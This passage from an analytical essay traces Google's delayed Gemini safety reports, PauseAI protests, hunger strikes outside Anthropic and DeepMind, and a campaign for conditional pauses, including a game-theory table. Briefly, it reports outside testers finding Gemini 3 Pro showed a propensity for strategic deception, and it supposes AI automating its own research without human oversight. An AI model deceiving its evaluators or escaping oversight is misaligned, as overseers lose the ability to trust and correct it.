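The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He could think of two explanations, which Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Either Google had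 released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it had finished them and now had a policy of withholding the results until a model reached all users. Doshi's account fits the second explanation much better, and nobody has produced evidence for the first. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a more complete report "once per model family".

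On 28 April Google added a 17-page document of results from specific evaluations. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not identify them. A longer report followed in late June. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, none of the reports published by then named the testers or made clear whether any government had taken part.

The information that Google published late was useful. According to Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable enough at hacking to reach one of the company's "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may be getting close to a level at which it could cause severe harm. Google concluded that the model had not reached that level, and it may well have been right. But for about a month, the public could use the model without being able to read the evidence for that conclusion.

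### The protest of 30 June 2025

PauseAI announced that its protest at DeepMind's London headquarters would be its biggest yet, with more than 100 people. Business Insider counted about 60, still far more than the two protesters of May 2023. The protesters chanted slogans and held a mock trial of the company. Google did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress on AI, flew in from Philadelphia for what seems to have been the same protest. He told the local paper that AI companies should be regulated like meat packers or hairdressers, and that at present a model "just gets made and put into the wild" (Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*).

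PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* has three demands:

1. Google DeepMind should define deployment in the ordinary sense, so that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".
2. It should say in advance when the safety report on each new model will come out.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent third parties involved in testing, and give the exact dates of their tests.

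PauseAI acknowledged that these requests were small compared with its goal of a moratorium on frontier development, and that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But it argued that the precedent mattered. If companies could ignore their safety promises now, when the risks were fairly low and the promises were easy to keep, PauseAI saw little hope of holding them to anything once competition was fiercer and the models were more dangerous.

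This is a good argument, and it does not depend on believing that AI is about to kill everyone. Google said it had already done the tests, so publishing the results on the day of release should have taken little extra effort. If a company won't make a small effort to keep a promise, outsiders have a reason to doubt that it would make a large sacrifice, such as holding back a profitable model. The signatories agreed in commitment IV to hold back a model in an extreme case.

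PauseAI's case was weaker when it described its request as "just that Google honour the promises they've already made". None of its three demands is in the Seoul commitments. The companies had not agreed on what counts as deployment, set dates for reports, or promised to name every tester for every model. PauseAI was asking Google to make vague promises precise, which is different from asking it to keep them. The request was still sensible, because the vagueness had allowed the dispute to arise.

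PauseAI's demand had moved closer to the text of the commitments. In an earlier version of the event page, the group asked Google to "conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models", which the commitments do not strictly require. In the later version, it asked instead for "timely and transparent reports" on the testing done before deployment.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his organisation was also worried about other companies' apparent violations, and had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. That seems a fair reason for a small group to choose a target, but it means the campaign's focus on Google is not evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals.

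### The letter from parliamentarians

After the protest, PauseAI volunteers emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis. PauseAI UK published the letter on 29 August 2025 with the names of 60 parliamentarians. It repeats the protest's three demands word for word and calls the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It also rejects the "experimental" label, saying that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

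PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 parliamentary signatories. They include former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, the Bishop of Oxford, and politicians from more than ten parties. Only 14 sit in the House of Commons, while 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have little say over how Britain regulates AI companies. Still, within two months of protesting in the street, PauseAI had a letter that national legislators could sign without endorsing or even mentioning a pause.

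Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, illustrated the complaint to TIME by imagining a carmaker that released a vehicle and invited the public to report back "when they crash or when they bump into pedestrians". The comparison is a little unfair, because Google said it had tested Gemini before release. A closer parallel would be a carmaker that ran crash tests but put the car on sale before showing anyone the results.

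The letter also overstates how unusual Google was. It says Google "would be among the first to abandon" the standards it had helped to set. That may be accurate, but only because several companies let their reporting slip within months of each other. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published a safety report for it 22 days later. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. When the letter came out, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

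Google had not answered Business Insider in June, but in response to the letter a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The spokesperson said that Google's models go through rigorous safety checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google sent much the same statement to Fortune.

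The company also gave TIME the facts it had withheld since April. It named three of the outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that UK AISI had received the model, but said this happened only after the release on 25 March.

That last detail makes the official statement look rather misleading. Anyone who read that UK AISI checks Google's models "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception, would assume that the institute had seen the model before the public did. The statement is defensible only if Google counts the months after 25 March as part of development, on the grounds that the model was still "experimental". The protesters had asked Google to give up this loose idea of deployment.

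It is not known whether the three private testers had access to the model before its release. A company might well hire a private contractor under a confidentiality agreement weeks before it was ready to involve a government. So, contrary to what some of Google's critics have argued, keeping the model from a government institute does not mean the company probably kept it from everyone else too.

Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI as it tried to align with the Trump administration's lighter approach. In September, within weeks of the letter, activists were on hunger strike outside DeepMind.

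### Which promises Google broke

PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I and "explicitly violated" commitment VIII. The first claim is about half right, and the second is right on balance.

Commitment I mainly requires assessing a model's risks before deploying it. Google has consistently said it did so, and the evaluations it published in April make this believable. PauseAI complained that the first report came almost a month late and left out external testing. But commitment I doesn't mention publication, so a late report is a failure of transparency under commitment VII or the introduction.

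The part of commitment I on outside evaluations is harder to judge. Google did not breach the wording, which only requires a company to "consider" such results "as appropriate", and the British government is not Google's home government. But it arguably breached the spirit. Testing by a government institute is most useful before release, when a bad result could still lead the company to delay the launch or add safeguards. Google had previously let UK AISI test Gemini models, then released its most capable one to the public before the institute had it. This considerably strengthens PauseAI's charge, though the group did not know about it when it wrote its verdict in June.

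On public reporting, Google's best defence is that it never agreed to a deadline. In an online exchange about the letter, a sceptic argued that a promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities is not a promise to do so on the day of deployment. This is correct, and Google kept the promise as worded because it did eventually report. But a safety report loses much of its value if it comes out after hundreds of millions of people have started using the model. The governments that announced these commitments presumably did not intend reports to come out that late.

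Google never publicly relied on the exception in commitment VII for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. That defence would have been odd, since the company later published the results and named three testers to a journalist.

Google did worst on Commitment VIII. In April 2025, Fortune asked it whether two governments' institutes had tested the model. Google did not say, left outside testing out of its first model card, and then referred to external testers without naming them. It gave no clear answer about UK AISI until August, five months after the release, when it answered in an email to a magazine rather than in a report of its own.

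One possible defence is again the lack of a deadline, but if five months of silence is compatible with a duty to explain, it is hard to see what would breach that duty. A better defence is that Commitment VIII does not require a separate explanation for each model, so a general account of how the company works with outsiders might be enough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", but that wording gives almost no information about how they are involved, which is what companies agreed to explain.

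After another participant pointed to commitments I and VIII, the sceptic in the online exchange agreed that Google had not fully complied, but added that perhaps he just did not care much about these particular commitments. Someone who thinks the real danger comes from much more powerful systems, or from models that companies use internally and never release, might reasonably feel that a late document about Gemini 2.5 Pro matters very little. PauseAI agreed that the model itself was not very dangerous, so it has to argue that habits formed now will carry over, which is plausible but difficult to prove.

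### Google's reports on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published a safety report much more quickly for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model on 18 November 2025 and the report the same month, so the gap was at most twelve days.

The report is also far more informative. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation of users, automation of AI research, and the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. In most of these areas, Google summarises outside testers' findings as well as its own. The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect some users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation. In another test, with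 about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, the outside testers found few overtly harmful answers.

The identity of these testers is still unknown. Google refers to them throughout as "third party evaluator(s)", so even their number is unclear. It describes them as specialist groups that choose their own methods, but does not say whether any of them belonged to a government. They tested a "similar earlier version" of the model rather than the final one, which suggests that they had access before the release. Google said its own checks had found no material change in capability between the two versions. Because Google gives no dates for the testing, it is unclear how long the testers had or whether their findings arrived in time to affect the launch.

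A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, argued that if Google named its testers, they could at least confirm that its summary of their work was accurate and that they had no grave objection to the release, even if their own detailed reports took longer. Google chooses the testers, decides which of their findings to publish and withholds their names, so the public has to take its word for what independent experts concluded. Confidentiality cannot be an absolute obstacle, because Google had given TIME three names three months earlier.

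Google also came closer to the protesters' idea of deployment. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it conducts a full risk assessment for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", and another if a later version is significantly more capable. An "experimental" release to the whole public would surely be an external deployment. But the statement only covers when Google assesses risk, and Google did not promise to publish a report when it releases the model. Google DeepMind's web page on frontier safety, which collects its frameworks and reports, has no publication timetable of the kind PauseAI asked for.

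On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model went first to a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists through the Fairwind Program. They received a version without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google's launch post came out on 13 October, the same day as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

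Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long, compared with six or eight for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It has a general section on independent external testing, a section on work with other third parties, and separate accounts of outside tests on weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google published this full report within about a month of letting the first outsiders use the model, and perhaps on the day of the wider launch. In 2025, it took about three months to produce its longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

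The staged release also exposed a weakness in PauseAI's first demand. PauseAI had defined a model as deployed once it was "publicly accessible". That definition covered a company that gave a model to everyone and called it an experiment, but it did not count Argon as deployed on 30 September, when people outside Google were already using it with fewer restrictions than the public would get. Google had a good reason to give these users access first, because they could find and repair security flaws before attackers had the same tool. But a report published only when the public gains access would come too late to inform anyone about the risks of the earlier stage.

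Google did the same with its next model. On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced the model as the company's strongest yet and especially skilled in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that it topped a prominent ranking of AI models while only cyber defenders could use it. Under the definition that PauseAI and the parliamentarians had asked Google to adopt, the company had not yet deployed its most powerful model.

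## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, three days after PauseAI UK published the parliamentarians' letter to Hassabis, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Within a week, two more men were fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing advanced AI, while the men in London asked Hassabis only for a one-sentence public statement. Others who feared that AI could cause human extinction disagreed about whether the men should be fasting.

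### Reichstadter's 30 days at Anthropic

Reichstadter had previously fasted for two weeks in April 2022 outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, asking her to declare a climate emergency. Reporters introduced him in 2025 as the founder of Stop AI, but *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he had left the group that August amid internal disputes, so the strike seems to have been his own project. He was also facing trial for chaining OpenAI's doors shut, and police later arrested him at OpenAI again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

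His last meal was chicken and pasta on 31 August. After that he had only water, electrolytes and vitamins, and he counted the days on a chalkboard bearing a demand that Anthropic stop "the race to general intelligence". On the ninth day he said he was "holding up okay" (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*).

Anthropic was a slightly odd target, since it emphasizes safety research more than most of its rivals. Reichstadter chose it partly because Amodei had already conceded the risk. "This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025). He cited the 22-word statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed in 2023.

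Michaël Trazzi, who would soon start the London strike, thought Anthropic was a good tactical choice. He explained why in a comment on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a LessWrong post that reproduced Reichstadter's public statement. Stop AI had already got into trouble at OpenAI, so security there would probably have removed a striker sooner. Many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, and a hunger striker at the entrance might start arguments among them. Amodei had talked more about the dangers of AI than other chief executives, so he would look inconsistent if his company treated a striker badly. Trazzi also thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's.

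Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days. In his closing words, which Morgan quotes, he called AI development a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and accused governments of protecting it. It is unclear why he stopped then. Two weeks in, he had told The San Francisco Standard that he would go on until Amodei agreed to meet him, and Amodei is not known to have agreed.

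### Trazzi and Sheremet at DeepMind

Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman, had been an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He had since moved into film and short videos about AI policy. He began fasting outside DeepMind's London headquarters on about 5 September and said he was there to support Reichstadter. Reichstadter told Wilkins that they had not coordinated the strikes beforehand.

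In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, Trazzi (2025) wrote that he did not think existing models could directly cause a catastrophe. He feared that AI would become able to automate its own research and build stronger successors without human oversight. This might lead, he wrote, to a system far better than any person at engineering viruses, for example. He thought AI would more likely than not get that far before 2030. His more personal reason for the strike was that people who talked about a danger this grave were not acting as though they believed in it.

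Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined him a day or two later. In his opening statement he said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Trazzi fasted for about a week. On 11 September he announced that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. Sheremet continued. Two days later, about a week into his fast, he spoke by video call with Reichstadter, who coached him on what to take and told him the story of Sodom, the city God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people in it. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," Reichstadter said. It is unclear when or why Sheremet ended his fast.

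### The letter to Amodei

Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in Anthropic's lobby. In *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), he says he delivered it on 2 September, though other reports say he did so on the first day of the strike. By his own account, he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything he could to stop the global race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger.

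His public statement went further, calling on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to repair the harm their work had already caused and to make sure the public understood the danger. By the middle of the month he was also asking the company to use its resources to halt the race through international negotiations.

He objected to general AI systems that would exceed human abilities. Despite the headline in The San Francisco Standard, he was not asking for an end to all AI. "I think great things could be done with very limited systems," he said in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025). Anthropic had just raised $13 billion to build the kind of system he opposed, and one man's hunger strike was unlikely to stop it.

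The meeting was a far more realistic request. It would have taken an hour of Amodei's time and committed him to nothing, and Reichstadter said it would be enough. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins. Amodei may have worried, reasonably, that agreeing would encourage others to starve themselves for an appointment. Still, he had publicly said that AI companies owed people honesty about what was coming, and he could have offered a written answer instead.

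### The sentence that Trazzi and Sheremet wanted from Hassabis

*Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces Trazzi's statement, which began much like Reichstadter's. He called on DeepMind's management, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race. He then asked, more concretely, that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if every other big developer agreed to stop. Sheremet made the same request in the same words.

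Reichstadter's demand would have required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did, while Trazzi's would have let DeepMind continue as before until every major rival also agreed to stop. PauseAI had made a similar request in October 2023, when it urged companies to support a pause in principle, but Trazzi asked one named man to say a specific sentence. Trazzi hoped that if enough leaders said it, they could coordinate a pause, and he later based his 2026 marches on the same idea.

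Trazzi did not always word the request the same way. He told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to say he would not "release any more frontier models" if the other laboratories also stopped, and the essay published under his own name also refers to releases. This is a much weaker demand, because a company that stopped releasing models could keep training them and use them privately to speed up its research, which Trazzi said he feared most. Both articles came from conversations with a reporter, so he was probably speaking loosely, and his written statement is the better guide to what he wanted.

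Reporters also blurred the difference between the two strikes. Business Insider's summary said both men demanded that AI companies halt development. The San Francisco Standard made the opposite mistake, writing that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused as well.

### What the companies and their staff did

Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind immediately answered Business Insider's request for comment in the first week. The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had still not responded publicly by 14 September. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither company had responded. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis is known to have spoken to the strikers or answered their demands during the fasts.

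During the strike, Trazzi said that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped in the street to offer support. He also reported conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who was apparently sympathetic in a vaguer way. Months later he wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". Trazzi is the only source for these accounts, and he did not say what the internal support consisted of. There is no sign that any employee pressed Hassabis to make the statement.

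A commenter who had told Trazzi before the strike that it made no sense later wrote that the conversations with Silver and the two employees were already a better result than he had expected. Mikhail Samin, who had criticised PauseAI's announcement of its 2024 protest at OpenAI, was less impressed. He pointed out that some people at DeepMind already thought human extinction was very likely and still worked there. He doubted that the strike had changed their minds or would change what they did, but he could imagine it giving them a reason to raise the subject with colleagues.

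Even less is known about the reaction inside Anthropic, where Trazzi had expected a striker to cause the most debate.

### Samin's case against the strikes

Samin wrote that he deeply respected the strikers' courage, but he objected to the tactic in these circumstances. He argued that a hunger strike can be very powerful if it has a just demand, a sound strategy, a group of supporters, and a target that must either grant the demand or look like a villain for refusing. He thought that AI companies would never make concessions this large because a few outsiders were fasting. He had talked to Reichstadter before the strike began and came away thinking that Reichstadter was fasting because it felt like the proper thing to do, without a real explanation of how it would help. Samin called this "vibe-protesting".

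Trazzi replied that most of this applied to the strike at Anthropic, not his own, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought his request was reasonable given Hassabis's public statements about safety, and that a company like DeepMind could well grant it. He added that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that in that case a hunger strike was the wrong tool, because it works by making the target look bad for letting someone suffer.

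Other commenters found this odd. One asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing something wrong, especially when the alleged wrong is risking human extinction. Samin's distinction is real, though. Unlike a picket, which criticises a decision, a hunger strike makes the other side partly responsible for what happens to the striker's body. Trazzi wanted the pressure this creates while staying on good terms with Hassabis, which would have been difficult.

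They also disagreed about whether the sentence would be useful. Samin thought it extremely unlikely that every major company would agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so Hassabis's promise would never take effect and would be useful only as a statement of his views. He suggested asking Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. A commenter who was otherwise sceptical of the strikes replied that the demand was clever because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by accepting it, since the other companies would not agree, and the campaign for a pause would get a lot of publicity. Samin repeated that it would not bring about an actual halt.

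The commenter was right that Hassabis would have lost little by granting the demand, so Samin's first objection fails against the London strike. His second, about the villain, is harder to answer. Trazzi made the request small enough for Hassabis to accept, but this also made it easy to ignore. Few members of the public had any opinion on whether Hassabis should make a conditional promise about frontier models, so few would think badly of him for saying nothing.

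Samin's preferred demand was closer to Reichstadter's than Samin seems to have noticed. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to work for an international halt, and he told Zhou that the world's superpowers should agree to prohibit advanced AI. But he also demanded that Anthropic stop at once, and people remembered that demand.

### Pressure or publicity

A hunger strike can put pressure on a company or draw public attention to an issue, and the critics assessed the two separately.

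The strikes were a weak form of pressure. The commenter who had talked to Trazzi beforehand told him that DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die, and that if he was, he would be throwing away a life in which he could do much more good. Sheremet had announced that he would stay for three weeks at most, so nobody could take his fast as a threat to starve to death. Trazzi answered that other people might follow his example, and Sheremet did. But another critic observed that recruiting more strikers does not help if none of them is willing to die either, and is worse if some of them are.

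Trazzi and Reichstadter had better reasons to expect attention. Going a week without food is unpleasant enough to show that a person is sincere, even if he never intends to die. Several people defended the strikes on these grounds, arguing that the public first has to see extinction from AI as a subject that serious people discuss. One thought that even if the strikes failed, they might help the movement recognise a better opportunity to use the tactic later.

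Samin's reply was the best argument in the exchange. The public needs to learn that leading scientists are frightened of AI, and why, but a hunger strike by itself shows only that the striker is very frightened. People who already think the fear is absurd may conclude that he is a crank. Reichstadter and Trazzi tried to address this by citing expert warnings in their statements, and Reichstadter surrounded himself with signs, but a passer-by or a reader of headlines would mostly have noticed the fast.

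The strikers got more coverage than some critics had predicted. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* also appeared, a commenter expected the fast to interest only people who already agreed with Reichstadter. Within two weeks, Business Insider, Futurism and a San Francisco newspaper had written about it. A second commenter on the same page had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to be conclusive about them.

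Some of the strikers' reasons had little to do with effectiveness. "Let us act as if this emergency is real," Reichstadter wrote, and Trazzi said he was "aligning actions with beliefs". Someone who thinks that what happens inside a building may kill his children can fast outside it as a way of refusing to carry on as normal. Samin's point about strategy has little bearing on that motive, but it becomes relevant again once the striker is risking his life or encouraging other people to risk theirs.

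### Health risks and imitation

Samin asked people not to risk their lives for something he was sure would change nothing, and said the movement did not need martyrs. Trazzi told him that he was monitoring his own health, that medics at King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency, and that strikes of this length were relatively safe. Trazzi fainted within days. He then sensibly took the doctors' advice, but he had clearly been too confident. Reichstadter's fast lasted about four times as long as Trazzi's.

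Some people in the discussion were prepared to accept much greater risks. One wrote that he would willingly die to reduce the chance of human extinction by a fairly small percentage, and that risking one's own life was very different from risking someone else's. Another replied that people have wasted their lives for causes often enough to justify a firm rule against it. The same person also worried that someone who was already suicidal might use the risk from AI to justify dying instead of getting help. This is a serious concern in a movement whose members believe that everyone may soon be killed, even if none of the three strikers was suicidal. A rule against dying for the cause would still have allowed a short fast under medical supervision.

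The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who expected little publicity was more worried that attention from fellow activists would encourage others to go on hunger strike. He thought the strike was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it. Remmelt, who published Trazzi's statement on LessWrong, also thought that hunger strikes "may become a trend", but only asked anyone considering one to take vitamins and electrolytes.

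As predicted, others imitated the hunger strike. Trazzi copied Reichstadter within days, and Sheremet joined Trazzi. In San Francisco, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, told a reporter that she might start her own fast. The strikers wanted others to join, and Trazzi had hoped for this from the start, so he saw the imitation his critics feared as a sign that the protest was working. Whether this was reckless depends mostly on who joins and who looks after them, and organisers who appeal to the public have little control over either.

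### Trazzi's documentary

During the strike, Trazzi told Samin that he would be happy to discuss it again at the end of the year. Instead, he released a 22-minute documentary on 8 January 2026. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) called it the best follow-up he could offer. He said it explained why he had fasted and what the protest's main impact had been. In the accompanying post, he mentioned coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and the support from DeepMind employees.

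Samin had said he would change his mind "somewhat" if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. The list in Trazzi's post shows that large news organisations took an interest, which is an achievement for three protesters, but it does not show how many people saw the coverage or what they thought of it. Trazzi was also judging his own protest. He did not claim that Hassabis had said the sentence.

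## The demand that each company pause if the others do

During the fasts, Hassabis did not promise to pause if the other companies did, but Trazzi kept asking. In 2026 Trazzi put the same request to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through a new campaign, Stop the AI Race, which held marches between company offices instead of hunger strikes. In its call for the first march, Stop the AI Race (2026) also says that independent auditors should check that every laboratory keeps to the pause.

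### Why a conditional promise is easier to give

A company that pauses alone gives up income and falls behind rivals that continue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, says that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. A company that promises to pause only if its rivals do gives up nothing until they agree, and pausing is then much less risky.

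Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause or continue. The made-up scores below show how good each outcome is for them, counting both profit and safety. The two columns differ only in how much a company gains by continuing while its rival pauses.

| What they do | Small gain from racing alone | Large gain from racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 4 |
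| Both continue | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 2 |
| A continues, B pauses | A 3, B 0 | A 6, B 0 |
| A pauses, B continues | A 0, B 3 | A 0, B 6 |

When the gain is small, A does best by copying B. If B pauses, A scores 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing. If B continues, A scores 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. But A doesn't know what B will do. With these scores and without any assurance, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

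A conditional promise removes that risk. If B refuses to join, A continues and scores 2, as it would have done anyway. If B makes the same promise, both pause and score 4. Cheating would bring only 3, so mutual promises are enough to keep both paused.

Conditional promises have to be worded carefully. If two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without ever pausing, because neither has to go first. A workable promise would be something like "we will pause on 1 March if all our rivals have signed this by then". The campaign's demand has no date, so even if every chief executive agreed to it, somebody would still have to arrange the start of the pause.

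When the gain is large, a company scores more by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses. Both companies would prefer a joint pause to a race, and both might sincerely promise one, but each could then gain 2 points by secretly breaking its promise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as one.

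Inspections can change the result. Suppose that when inspectors catch a company cheating, its rival resumes work at once and both end up with the 2 points of an ordinary race. If inspectors catch cheats half the time, cheating is worth 4 points on average, the same as keeping the promise, and at any higher rate keeping the promise is better. If they catch only a quarter, cheating is worth 5 on average, so the agreement also needs a penalty of more than 4 points for a company that gets caught.

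These calculations understate how hard real inspections would be. Training runs are, in Anthropic's words, "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and a company that kept training in secret could take the lead while the others paused. If inspectors found out only after it had built a system that gave it a decisive advantage, a penalty might come too late.

Which column is closer to reality depends partly on what the executives believe. An executive who thinks that a careless race could kill everyone, himself included, will see little to gain from racing alone. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and an executive who agrees with him will see a great deal to gain.

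The condition also becomes harder to meet with each company it covers. If a company has five major rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about a third of the time. Their decisions would not be independent, though, because every public promise would put some pressure on the companies that had not yet made one, and the campaign depends on that pressure.

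### What Hassabis and Amodei said in Davos

In January 2026 both men attended the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

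Hassabis also said he had long hoped that the world's best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together in an international body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

This was closer to the sentence Trazzi wanted than anything Hassabis had said during the fasts, but it still fell short. Chang had asked Hassabis what he would advocate, and Hassabis did not say what DeepMind would do. Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon.

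Hassabis and Amodei also appeared together in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. Hassabis said "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, but would require coordination. Amodei thought AGI might be only one or two years away. He said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years, and asked, "Why can't we slow down to Demis's timeline?"

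"Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes said.

Amodei replied that they couldn't, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and it would be very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said this would leave "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was "very confident" the two of them could work out.

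In terms of the example, Amodei treated his rivalry with DeepMind as the small-gain case, where trust might be enough, and the rivalry with China as the large-gain case. His offer to work things out with Hassabis depended on an export policy that neither of them controlled.

The campaign has described these remarks more generously. According to its page for the march in March, Amodei told the Davos audience that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. According to the page for the following march, also by Stop The AI Race (2026), he would "figure something out" if the two of them were the only ones in the race. Neither phrase appears in the transcript of the joint session. Amodei may have used them in another interview that week, but in this exchange he talked about slowing down, which is a smaller step than a pause.

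### The march of 21 March 2026

In February 2026, the month after Davos, Anthropic removed commitments from its safety policy to pause if its models became too dangerous, whatever its competitors were doing. Stop the AI Race cited the change as a reason to march again in the summer. The change supports the campaign's view that companies under competitive pressure will not stop alone. But it also suggests that the commitment the campaign wants may be unreliable, because a company could later delete it too.

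On Saturday 21 March, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street in San Francisco, then moved on to OpenAI and xAI. They wanted Amodei, Altman and Musk each to commit publicly to pausing if the others did. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of people at Anthropic, while the organisers put the turnout at about 200. The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and David Krueger, who had spoken at the QuitGPT rally at OpenAI earlier that month.

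Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". He treated enforcement, the hardest part, only briefly. If companies can gain a lot by cheating, a pause is fairly easy to agree to but hard to enforce, and promises alone don't provide inspectors or penalties. The campaign's announcement calls for independent auditors, so Trazzi was presumably aware of the problem.

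Campbell's report includes no comment from the three companies. There is no known reply to the marchers from Altman or Musk.

### Anthropic's June statement and the march of 11 July

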